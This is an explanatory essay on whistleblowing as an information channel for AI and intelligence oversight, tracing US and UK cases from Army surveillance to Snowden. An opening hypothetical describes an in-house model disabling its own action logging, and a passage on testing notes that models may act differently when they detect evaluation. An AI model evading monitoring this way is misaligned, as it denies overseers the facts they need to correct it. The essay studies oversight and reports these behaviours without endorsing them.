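# Insider disclosure as a source of information for governing frontier and military AI

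## What insider disclosure is and why overseers depend on it

Insider disclosure happens when someone who works or worked at an organisation passes information about it to a person outside its chain of command, such as a legislator, inspector, regulator or journalist. Most people call this whistleblowing, though governments tend to reserve that word for disclosures they regard as lawful. Insider disclosure matters most where secrecy is part of the work, as in intelligence, weapons programmes and the companies that build advanced AI.

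In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her team tests a model that the company uses in-house to write software, and in a few runs the model switches off the tool that logs its actions. The company must periodically send its state regulator a summary of the risks from such internal use. Her manager decides that the odd runs were a fluke of the test set-up and leaves them out of the summary. The regulator now has an information gap, meaning that it needs a fact for a decision but will not learn it from any existing report, test or audit. If the engineer writes to the regulator about the runs, she makes an insider disclosure. It is a protected disclosure if a law shields her from punishment because of what she disclosed and to whom. If she gives the logs to a reporter without authorization or such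 legal protection, it is a leak. Either way, the company might retaliate, which means penalizing her for the disclosure, for example by dismissing her or cancelling her equity.

The manager may be right that the result was a fluke, so someone still has to check the engineer's claim. But the regulator cannot check a result it has never heard of.

### Why the facts stay inside

Any overseer is at a disadvantage because the organisation it watches holds the facts and chooses which to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observed that most of what outsiders know about AI developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures. It cited a 2024 index that scored the major developers on openness, using reports the developers had submitted. The average score was 31% for what they revealed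 about their measures against risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

The problem is worse for models that companies use only internally. When a company sells a product, its users, its competitors and independent researchers all generate information about it, whether or not the company wants them to. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, pointed out that these sources generate no such information about a model in purely internal use. The internal model may also differ from the public one. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs.

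Kwon and Casper also described a circular problem for regulators. To show that a law applies to a company, a regulator needs to know how large the company's models are and how it uses them, but often can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. They gave the example of a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves. Even if the department had that power, they argued, a company could run a highly capable in-house system for years in breach of the act, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. Their argument is based on the bill's text and is not a finding about any company, but it gives a clear reason why insiders might matter.

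Property law adds to the secrecy. In a 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Berkeley law professor Katyal argued that trade secrecy keeps people from examining the algorithms that affect them. Courts have too often refused to give defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Katyal proposed whistleblower protection to counter this secrecy.

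Governments have the same difficulty with their own secret agencies, even though the duty to report is much stronger. US law requires the President to keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and illegal activities (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2023). Congress may still need insiders to disclose illegal activities, because the people who must report them may be the people who approved them.

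### Four ways of finding out

An overseer can require reports, send in inspectors or auditors, have outsiders run tests, or hear from insiders.

Required reports are cheap and regular, but overseers predictably miss whatever the reporting body leaves out or thinks unimportant. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risk from internal use, but not the underlying test data. Each company also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagined a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be substantially different, although no single adjustment was big enough to report. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and they give the regulator little idea of normal operation. Even a complete report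 may reach very few people. When the President judges it essential, notice of the most sensitive covert actions goes to eight congressional leaders instead of the full intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service describes this "Gang of Eight" procedure in *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*.

Inspections and audits make overseers less dependent on an organisation's own account. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper contrasted this with AI, where most duties begin only when a company releases a model. An inspector who is there every day can notice things nobody thought to report, while an auditor who visits with a list mostly finds what is on it. The power to obtain documents on request is of little use to someone who does not know which ones to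 request. In the engineer's case, an auditor might well have the right to see the test logs but would probably have no reason to ask for those particular runs.

In outside testing, a third-party evaluator independent of the developer examines the developer's models or incidents. Bommasani and colleagues saw three strengths in this approach: the number of people willing to do the work, the variety of their backgrounds and their freedom from commercial ties. But evaluators need access and permission. Many companies' terms of service forbid probing that safety research requires, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it. The findings also depend on how much time and access the evaluator had, who paid for the work and what the contract allowed the evaluator to publish. An evaluator given the same model and tools could rediscover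 the engineer's result, but testing a model would not reveal that a manager had decided in a meeting to drop a result.

Insiders can know about that meeting. They see when a superior overrules an objection and when practice departs from the written safety policy, which the other methods handle badly. But they are the least dependable of the four sources. Kwon and Casper noted that the method works only if an employee recognises a problem, understands that it matters to a regulator and accepts a career risk that legal protection does not remove. Because large organisations divide their work, an employee may see something alarming without knowing the innocent explanation that a colleague has. Nobody can schedule a disclosure to arrive when a decision is due.

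For these reasons, few people propose replacing other sources of information with insiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, lists whistleblower protections alongside disclosure rules and monitoring as ways to give regulators "visibility". *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) presents a whistleblower programme as a potential "force multiplier" that makes other regulations work better. With a tip, for example, an auditor knows which log to ask for. An overseer with a permanent presence on site and full access to records presumably needs insiders less than one who receives a summary every three months.

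Congress reached a similar view of its own position in 1998, when it found that the lack of a statutory channel for intelligence employees "may have impaired the flow of information" its committees needed, according to the Congressional Research Service history *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024). Congress was right to say "may", since a committee cannot count the things it was never told.

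### Who may hear what

The engineer would probably report internally first, to her manager, a compliance office, the board or an anonymous company line. This is often the quickest way to get a fault fixed, and it keeps trade secrets and state secrets inside the organisation. But the overseer still won't know about the fault unless the organisation passes the report on, and the person who receives the complaint may be the one who left out the result. External reporting goes to somebody who does not answer to that person.

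An inspector general works inside a US government department but reports both to its head and to Congress. Seventy inspectors general operated under federal statutes in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They audit programmes, investigate individuals, subpoena documents and take complaints from employees, whose identities they are supposed to protect. Department heads cannot normally stop an audit, although some may do so on national security grounds. Most inspectors general must report particularly serious problems to the department head immediately, and the head must send the report unaltered to Congress within seven days.

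An inspector general's independence depends on the government of the day. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without the legally required notice to Congress. A court agreed that the removals were improper but did not reinstate the inspectors general while the case continued. Vacancies stayed high through 2025 and 2026. In autumn 2025, the White House budget office also withheld money from the council that inspectors general share, and some web portals for reporting fraud and waste were offline for more than a month.

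The House and Senate each have a small intelligence committee that oversees the spy agencies on behalf of the rest of Congress. The committees receive secret briefings, hold most of their hearings behind closed doors and write the yearly bill that authorises the agencies' spending, which gives them bargaining power. The Senate created its committee in May 1976, after an investigation led by Senator Frank Church documented abuses and illegal acts by US officials at home and abroad, according to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, an account from Senator Carl Levin's office.

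A person with a security clearance can lawfully report secret matters to these committees through a classified channel. DeVine laid out the usual sequence for an "urgent concern". The employee complains to the inspector general, who has 14 days to send a credible complaint to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's security instructions. So the agency usually learns of the complaint before Congress does.

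Whether a disclosure is protected or a leak depends on both its content and its recipient. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, describes whistleblowing in *What Is Whistleblowing?* as getting "the right information to the right people." Those people are supervisors, inspectors general and a few other officials, and nobody without a clearance qualifies. No whistleblower law protects an intelligence employee who gives classified material to a newspaper, however serious the wrongdoing it exposes.

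Outside the classified world, the line between a protected disclosure and a leak is less obvious. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling marshals' missions during a hijacking alert. According to the case summary on FindLaw, he thought this was dangerous and illegal and told a reporter, and the agency fired him. Federal employees have protection for such disclosures unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court ruled that this exception did not apply to MacLean, because the ban came from the agency's own regulations and not from a statute (Roberts, 2015). If Congress had written the ban into a statute, the same disclosure would have been an unprotected leak.

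MacLean believed he was reporting both a crime and a danger, but insiders often have evidence only of a danger. US law partly covers such cases for federal employees, because it protects disclosing evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as evidence of lawbreaking. Under the U.S. Code, disagreement with a lawful policy decision is not protected unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision reveals lawbreaking, such a danger or serious mismanagement. Many protections in other sectors cover only reports of lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues describe the consequence for AI, where a company might release a model without following its own published safety procedure and create a real risk without breaking any law.

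Whether information counts as insider disclosure depends heavily on whether it is "specific". A log of a model switching off its monitor is specific, while a researcher's conviction that the company is moving too fast is closer to a policy dispute, even if the researcher turns out to be right. An overseer could reasonably want to know about both.

### What happens after a disclosure

Getting information to an overseer is one thing and changing a practice is another. Four letters cover the outcomes:

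- **A**: a new standing overseer or a new duty to report, such as a permanent committee.
- **B**: the government or company ended the programme or narrowed it.
- **C**: the practice continued under new legal authority.
- **D**: nothing changed, or the main response was tighter secrecy.

The letters A and B mark oversight reforms, which are lasting changes in who may inspect an activity, what its managers must report or what they may do. C and D mark absorbed disclosures. One disclosure can receive two letters, since a legislature may create a new overseer and legalise the practice in the same act. An added R, as in "B (R)", marks a reform reversed within about ten years.

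The scale grades consequences and should not be read as a judgement on whether the insider was right. Grade C is the hardest to interpret. If legislators learn of a secret programme, debate it and vote to keep it, they now have the information they lacked, and some would call that oversight working. Others would say that the vote only settled the legal status of a programme nobody would have approved beforehand. Choosing between these readings requires the details of the case.

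The kinds of evidence on insider disclosure differ in what they can establish. Case histories can trace the steps from a disclosure to a hearing to a clause in a statute, but they over-represent famous disclosures, so they cannot give a success rate. Figures from established reporting programmes give rates, but only for the tips those programmes received. Experiments can isolate the effect of factors such as anonymity or a reward on people's willingness to report, but participants usually have far less at stake than a career. Surveys record what people expect they would do. The record of disclosures by AI company employees is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers only a few years. Statutes show what an employee could ask a court to enforce, which may differ considerably from what the employee believes before writing to a regulator. The research base is thin. *Insights for an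 AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* counts only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing in any field and one earlier paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI.

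## Intelligence and defence disclosures that led to reform

Between 1968 and 2013, at least six disclosures from inside the US defence and intelligence agencies led to oversight reform. Each has an A or B rating on the outcome scale, though the reforms often addressed only part of what the insiders had exposed.

### Christopher Pyle and Army surveillance of civilians

Christopher Pyle taught at the Army Intelligence School until July 1968. A few months before he left, he toured an intelligence facility and noticed a stack of computer punch cards about ordinary Americans. Most of these people had done nothing more than attend college talks, church meetings and other gatherings, according to the news site Common Dreams (2020). Baskir (1974), in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*, recalled that Pyle's evidence came largely from this brief tour and a few conversations.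 Baskir was chief counsel of the Senate's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, which spent the next four years on the matter.

The New York Times turned down Pyle's article, and the *Washington Monthly* published it in January 1970. Senior Army officials denied it. When members of Congress wrote asking for an explanation, the Army's general counsel sent them all the same long, reassuring reply, and most dropped the subject. Senator Sam Ervin, the subcommittee's chairman, had asked sixteen specific questions and noticed that the reply gave no details on any of them. Pyle had been talking to Ervin's staff, so they could see what the reply left out. In a second article that July, Pyle showed how the Army misled people with true statements. For example, it had admitted to publishing an identification list of people active in civil disturbances, but had not mentioned that the list also described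 people who had never taken part in one.

Even with Pyle's help, the inquiry nearly ended. Ervin cancelled the hearings he had planned for autumn 1970, and Baskir admitted that after nine months his staff "had in fact only scratched the surface". Then NBC broadcast a documentary on the surveillance, and a former Army intelligence sergeant named John O'Brien wrote to the politicians who appeared in it. The staff had believed that the Army was mostly watching people involved in violence, but O'Brien said that it also watched established political figures. Pyle and a reporter interviewed him for 36 hours to test his story, and Ervin then told the Senate that the Army had reportedly targeted 800 people in Illinois alone, including a sitting senator and a congressman. Other former agents also came forward, including one who, according to the Congressional Record, had served on the task force that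 handled Congress's questions about the programme.

Ervin could hold hearings, but he had trouble getting documents. According to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), the Defense Department handed over a second batch of files only after Ervin said he might ask the Senate for subpoena power. The staff estimated that the Army had reasonably current files on the politics of at least 100,000 civilians. The responsible political appointees of two administrations learned of the data banks only after Pyle's first article. For the first year of the inquiry, neither the Army nor the Defense Department admitted that a computer that tracked protests existed, although the officers who drafted answers to Congress had worked in the same room as it.

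The Army argued that it needed the information to plan for riots. That was a serious argument after the summer of 1967, and in 1968 the Army expected it might have to send 10,000 troops to each of 25 cities at once. Ervin accepted that the officers had meant no harm. But his staff found that, with few exceptions, the files had no demonstrable connection to military needs, and the Army's own general counsel called them worthless.

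The Army issued tighter rules in June 1970 and again that December, but a classified supplement issued with the December rules altered them in important ways. The Army also destroyed many of the files. Ervin introduced a bill for a criminal ban, but Congress never passed it. He had more success with the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires federal agencies to publish a notice of each system of records they keep on individuals and generally bars them from recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Pyle's disclosures contributed to the act, but so did Watergate and a government study of computer records.

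The courts gave less help. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could not sue merely because the existence of the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific harm, which is hard to do when the files are secret. The lawsuit still helped Ervin's staff. To satisfy the trial court, the government promised to keep a copy of each computer printout it destroyed, and the staff worked from those copies.

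Pyle had already left the Army when he published, so it could not fire him. Ervin's subcommittee took him on as a consultant, and he later became a professor. The Army threatened serving agents with prosecution if they talked, and it replaced short-term agents with career staff. The subcommittee concluded that unless more former agents came forward, it would probably never learn how far the Army had cut back.

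The surveillance falls under B and the Privacy Act under A. The threats against serving agents fall under D because they made another disclosure less likely. The limits on surveillance seem to have held for about thirty years, until 2005, when a Pentagon database of threat reports called TALON was found to include peaceful antiwar protests.

### The CIA reports of December 1974

On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh, relying on unnamed officials, reported in the New York Times that the CIA had run a large illegal operation inside the United States against the antiwar movement and other dissidents. The CIA had already collected much of this information in 1973, when its director ordered employees to report anything that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their list included mail-opening and the operation against dissidents, which the agency called CHAOS. According to *CI in the Turbulent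 1960s and 1970s*, a history of US counterintelligence, the matter then lay dormant until Hersh's article.

A few overseers took no public action even though they knew about the list. The next director, William Colby, had briefed the senior members of Congress responsible for the CIA. One of them, Representative Lucien Nedzi, later chaired the House's first inquiry into the agency. The House had to replace his committee after his colleagues learned that he had known about the abuses for more than a year.

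President Ford appointed a commission, and each house of Congress set up a committee that could subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate committee, led by Frank Church, began on 27 January 1975 and worked for fifteen months. Church wrote in his transmittal letter to the Church Committee's final report (1976) that allegations of abuse and public concern had led to the inquiry. The investigation went well beyond Hersh's story. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the agencies had at times broken specific statutes, sometimes after intentionally disregarding the legal questions. The FBI had opened 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" between 1955 and 1975. The committee also learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had for decades received copies of international telegrams from three telegraph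 companies. The Defense Secretary ended that arrangement, SHAMROCK, in May 1975, during the committee's investigation.

The House committee under Otis Pike fought the administration harder and achieved less. It voted to hold Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in contempt for refusing to produce documents. In January 1976 the full House voted not to publish the committee's report without the President's approval. Someone leaked it to the journalist Daniel Schorr, and the *Village Voice* printed much of it. The text appeared in book form as *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992).

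One famous source for these inquiries was a group of antiwar activists from outside the FBI. In March 1971 they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole more than a thousand documents and mailed some of them to newspapers and members of Congress. The papers pointed to COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign since 1956 to disrupt domestic political groups, and the FBI formally ended it within weeks. The break-in is part of the history of oversight, but it isn't evidence about insiders, since legal protection for employees would not have produced the disclosure.

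The lasting changes came between 1976 and 1978. The Senate made its intelligence committee permanent in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, which put wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States under a special court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government generally has to show the court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. The act also set up procedures for congressional oversight. These arrangements lasted 23 years before President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretapping outside them.

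Officials said that exposure was damaging the CIA's ability to work. After gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975, supporters of the agency blamed the climate the investigations had created. An Athens newspaper and a magazine run by critics of the CIA had published his name, but neither committee had. After the attacks of September 2001, some critics argued that the 1970s reforms had also done longer-term harm by keeping intelligence from criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission traced much of the failure to share intelligence to rules the Justice Department wrote in 1995, which it said officials had misunderstood and misapplied.

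Hersh's sources stayed anonymous, so there is no record of retaliation against them, but senior CIA officials lost their jobs. Colby forced out James Angleton, the agency's counterintelligence chief, within days of the story. Ford dismissed Colby the next year, after Colby had cooperated with the committees.

The permanent intelligence committees and the FISA court are the clearest examples in this history of disclosure leading to new institutions. Disclosure also helped end SHAMROCK, though most of the credit belongs to the investigators. It did not end CHAOS, which the CIA had closed in March 1974, nine months before the article.

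### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

Ernest Fitzgerald was a civilian cost expert for the Air Force. He knew that the C-5A, a giant transport plane Lockheed was building, was far over budget. On 13 November 1968 he told a congressional subcommittee led by Senator William Proxmire that the overrun could reach about $2 billion. He disclosed this through an official channel, by answering a legislator's question at a public hearing.

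Proxmire could call more witnesses, and so could other committees. Testimony to a House subcommittee in 1969 showed that Air Force officials had removed overrun figures from internal reports, partly because they feared for Lockheed's position in the stock market. The figures were missing even though the system already had budget reviews, auditors and regular reporting. The Air Force eventually bought 81 of the planes instead of the roughly 120 it had planned.

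Fitzgerald lost his career tenure within weeks of testifying. His superiors then gave him minor work, including a review of the costs of a bowling alley in Thailand, and abolished his job in January 1970. The Air Force said it did so to save money. In a memo from the same period, a White House aide wrote that "loyalty is the name of the game" and gave Fitzgerald low marks for it, while acknowledging that he was a top cost expert.

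After more than three years, the Civil Service Commission ordered the Air Force to take Fitzgerald back. Its examiner found that the Air Force had removed him for personal reasons, not to save money, but that the evidence did not prove retaliation for his testimony. The second finding shows how hard retaliation was to establish, even for an employee whose dismissal President Nixon had publicly said he approved (his spokesman withdrew the statement the next day). Fitzgerald went on suing until 1982, when he regained a position like his old one. In the same year the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* that nobody can sue a president for damages over his official acts.

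Legal reform took much longer than the hearings. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 prohibited reprisals against federal employees who disclosed lawbreaking, waste or danger, and it created a Special Counsel to investigate their complaints. Few employees won under it. President Reagan blocked a stronger bill in 1988, and Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act the following year. Under the 1989 act, an employee has to show only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. If the Special Counsel declines to act, employees can take their cases to an administrative board.

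Fitzgerald's was one of several well-known cases behind these laws, and it would be an overstatement to say that his testimony caused them. It had a more direct effect on cost reporting. In 1969 the Pentagon began sending Congress regular cost reports on its major weapons, and in 1975 Congress made them compulsory. This reform earns an A. The whistleblower statutes earn a weaker A. They created a standing office with a duty to investigate, but left out the intelligence agencies. No one seriously alleged that the disclosure damaged security, although it did hurt Lockheed's reputation.

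### James Burton and live-fire testing

In the early 1980s, Air Force Colonel James Burton worked in the Pentagon office that oversaw weapons tests. The Army was then buying the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carried a squad of soldiers along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. Burton believed that a hit might set off the fuel and munitions, and he found that nobody had properly tested whether it would. He pushed for the Army to fire real Soviet-type weapons at fully loaded vehicles. According to his later memoir, the Army instead proposed using weaker warheads and filling the fuel tanks with water.

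Most of the evidence was technical and held in the Army's laboratory, so an outsider reading the results would have seen that the vehicle had passed. A reader had to know how the Army had set up the tests to notice the problem.

Burton mostly wrote memos to his superiors and circulated them widely. Copies reached members of Congress who were already sceptical of Pentagon procurement. Unlike Burton, these members could hold hearings, ask Congress's auditors to examine the tests and attach conditions to funding. The auditors reviewed the Bradley programme, and the Army ran more tests on loaded vehicles. Later versions of the Bradley had more armour and a lining to catch metal fragments.

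In November 1986 Congress wrote the principle into law for new weapons in general. A covered system may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed "realistic survivability testing". The statute defines this as firing munitions likely to be met in combat at a system configured for combat, including all the flammable and explosive materials it would normally carry. The tests must focus mainly on casualties among the system's users, and the Pentagon must report the results to Congress. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test, but must certify early in the programme that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explain how the Pentagon will assess the system instead.

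This statute is the closest precedent for mandatory safety tests on AI models, and it is useful mainly because it specifies the test conditions in detail. A law that required only "vulnerability testing" would have allowed tests with water in the fuel tanks. An AI equivalent might require a developer to test a model with the same tools, permissions and internet access that it has in actual use, and to report the set-up along with the score. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, has large developers publish safety frameworks of their own design. One important difference is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a Bradley that survives a given rocket once will probably survive it again.

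The Army had a reasonable case against Burton, though it did not justify presenting unrealistic tests as realistic ones. The Army had never claimed that the Bradley could withstand anti-tank weapons. Its engineers also argued that they learned more from building up data part by part than from destroying a few expensive vehicles that each allowed only a handful of shots. Later reviewers have agreed that full-scale tests are impractical for some systems, including large aircraft, and the waiver in the statute partly addresses this objection.

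The Pentagon tried more than once to move Burton out of the job. When the Air Force ordered him to Ohio in 1986, he retired instead. His disclosure gets an A because the law added requirements for testing and a report to Congress, and is still in force four decades later. Production of the Bradley continued throughout.

### Joseph Darby and Abu Ghraib

Joseph Darby, an Army reservist, served with a military police company at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq. He asked another soldier for pictures of the area and received discs that also held photographs of guards abusing and humiliating prisoners. In January 2004 he gave the photographs to the Army's Criminal Investigation Command, at first anonymously. Its agents were part of the Army but did not answer to the prison's commanders.

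The investigators could seize computers and question everyone in the photographs, and they started almost immediately. Within weeks, Major General Antonio Taguba, whom the Army appointed to examine the unit, documented "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses". The International Committee of the Red Cross had already visited the prison in October 2003 and complained to US commanders about the treatment of prisoners, but the abuse continued. Unlike the Red Cross complaint, Darby's disclosure included proof that nobody could explain away.

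In early 2004, Congress did not know how severe the prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib was. The Army had announced an investigation in one short press release, and most legislators first saw the photographs when CBS broadcast them in late April. Relatives of an accused soldier had already contacted the network. At a Senate hearing on 7 May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised for failing to tell Congress sooner.

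He also named Darby on live television, although Darby had asked the investigators to keep his name secret. Darby was eating in a crowded mess hall in Iraq at the time. The Army flew him home and put him and his wife under guard, and hostility in their home town kept them from moving back. Darby had used a proper channel, and no one prosecuted or demoted him, but he lost his protection when an official made his name public. A ban on dismissal could not have prevented this.

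Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, and the Army demoted the general in charge of the prison. The main change in law was the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005, which limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's published field manual and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody. But the Act also weakened judicial oversight by restricting the right of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to go to court. The field manual rule did not cover the CIA until President Obama extended it in 2009, and Congress wrote that extension into law in 2015.

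Military commanders said the photographs helped insurgents recruit and endangered US troops, and Obama cited that risk in 2009 when he refused to release more of them. The danger was probably real, but Darby had given the images to criminal investigators, not the press, and the harm came from what the photographs showed. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded in 2008 that the abuse was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own, since senior officials had approved harsh techniques that then spread to Iraq.

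This case earns a B for the new limits on interrogation. It produced no new standing overseer.

### Edward Snowden in the United States

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied a very large number of classified documents and gave many to journalists in 2013. The first story, on 5 June, revealed a secret FISA court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls, with the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because it needed the full set to search for the few that mattered.

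The second major disclosure concerned Section 702 of FISA, which Congress had added in 2008. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one and compel US companies to help. The government also collects Americans' messages with those targets.

The intelligence committees already knew about both programmes, but the rest of Congress, the public and the ordinary courts did not. Some committee members had serious doubts but could not describe classified programmes in public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly", and Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so.

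The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency in the executive branch with access to classified material, gathered the most useful further evidence. In *Statement of David Medine*, its chairman, Medine (2014), told the House Judiciary Committee about the board's January 2014 report. The board wrote that the telephone programme "lacks a viable legal foundation". The board had not found "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* reprints both passages. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented separately. They thought the government's legal reading was reasonable, and that a programme could be valuable even if it had not yet stopped a plot.

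That did not end the programme. A year later, the board's tracking of its recommendations listed the first one, to end bulk collection, as "Not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The court could hear the case because the published order proved that the plaintiffs' phone company had handed over their records. In 2013, four months before Snowden's disclosures, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted them. That decision drew on *Laird v. Tatum*.

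Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, just after Section 215 had expired. Under the act, phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request them using a specific term such as a phone number. The act also required the government to publish or summarise significant FISA court opinions, and it gave the court independent lawyers who could argue against the government in important cases. In 2018 the NSA deleted years of records obtained under the new system after finding that it had received some it had no right to, and it then shut the programme down. The legal authority lapsed in 2020. The end of bulk collection is graded B, and the changes at the court are graded A.

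Section 702 fared differently. The same board reviewed it in July 2014 and found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, though it wanted tighter limits on searches for Americans' messages. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024, when it also widened the range of companies that must cooperate. This outcome is a C because legislators debated the programme in public, knew far more about it than they had in 2012 and chose to keep it.

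Section 702 has since lapsed, but Snowden was not the immediate cause. The House failed to pass an extension in June 2026, and the law expired on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues because the FISA court approved another year of it in March, and existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

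In November 2026, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to revive Section 702 before the new Congress took over. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to do it through the annual defence bill. Wyden and others were holding out for major reforms, and Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them. The government argues for renewal on the grounds that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The grade stays at C for now. It would rise to a B if Congress lets the remaining orders run out or requires warrants for searches of Americans' messages, though that would come thirteen or more years after the disclosure.

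### Snowden in Britain, and the argument over damage

Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, was copying huge volumes of traffic from undersea cables. British overseers had known less than their American counterparts, because the laws governing surveillance were so general that few members of Parliament knew what ministers had authorised under them. In 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence services ruled that GCHQ's access to data collected by the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed some of its internal safeguards during the case. Later that year the Home Secretary admitted for the first time that the agencies had also been collecting phone records in bulk under a 1984 law.

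Parliament responded with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The act explicitly authorised bulk interception, bulk hacking and bulk collection of communications records, and it let the government require internet companies to keep records of the services their customers connect to for up to a year. It also required a senior judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister does, and a single commissioner to oversee their use. The reform was therefore mixed, since the act strengthened oversight but also secured the powers in law. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the previous interception regime had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, but it accepted that states could intercept in bulk with adequate safeguards. It is impossible to know whether Parliament would have approved these powers if ministers had asked for them before building the systems.

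Federal prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in June 2013. The State Department revoked his passport, which left him in Moscow. He has lived in Russia ever since and became a citizen in 2022. The courts' later findings about the programmes did not change his legal status as a leaker.

Officials have made a stronger case that Snowden caused damage than they have for anyone else in this section. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he had taken some 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes of great interest to foreign adversaries. It said he had done tremendous damage to national security. British officials also said that they had lost coverage of targets because of his disclosures.

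His defenders answer that the journalists published only a small fraction of the material, that the 1.5 million figure counts what he may have taken and not what any adversary obtained, and that the detailed damage assessments remain secret. The secrecy matters most, because it prevents anyone outside government from checking the size of the harm. Officials had also told Congress that the surveillance programmes helped to stop dozens of terrorist plots. The oversight board examined the classified evidence and found that claim unsupported for the telephone records but fairly well supported for Section 702. It took a body with security clearances to establish which of the government's claims were sound, and no comparable body has published a review of the damage claims.

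## Disclosures that left the practice in place

Other insiders revealed as much as Fitzgerald or Burton did but changed far less. Some policies continued after they were exposed. Congress legalised one secret programme, and prosecutors charged a man who had helped auditors confirm a complaint. After the largest leak of military files, the main reform was a system for catching leakers. Most of these disclosures have defenders who say they had some effect, and in several cases the defenders are partly right.

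### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of US decisions on Vietnam since 1945, which ran to about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, had helped write it, and he began photocopying it in late 1969. The history showed that in 1964, while President Johnson was campaigning against a wider war, his administration was running covert raids on North Vietnam's coast and had drafted a congressional resolution authorising such a war.

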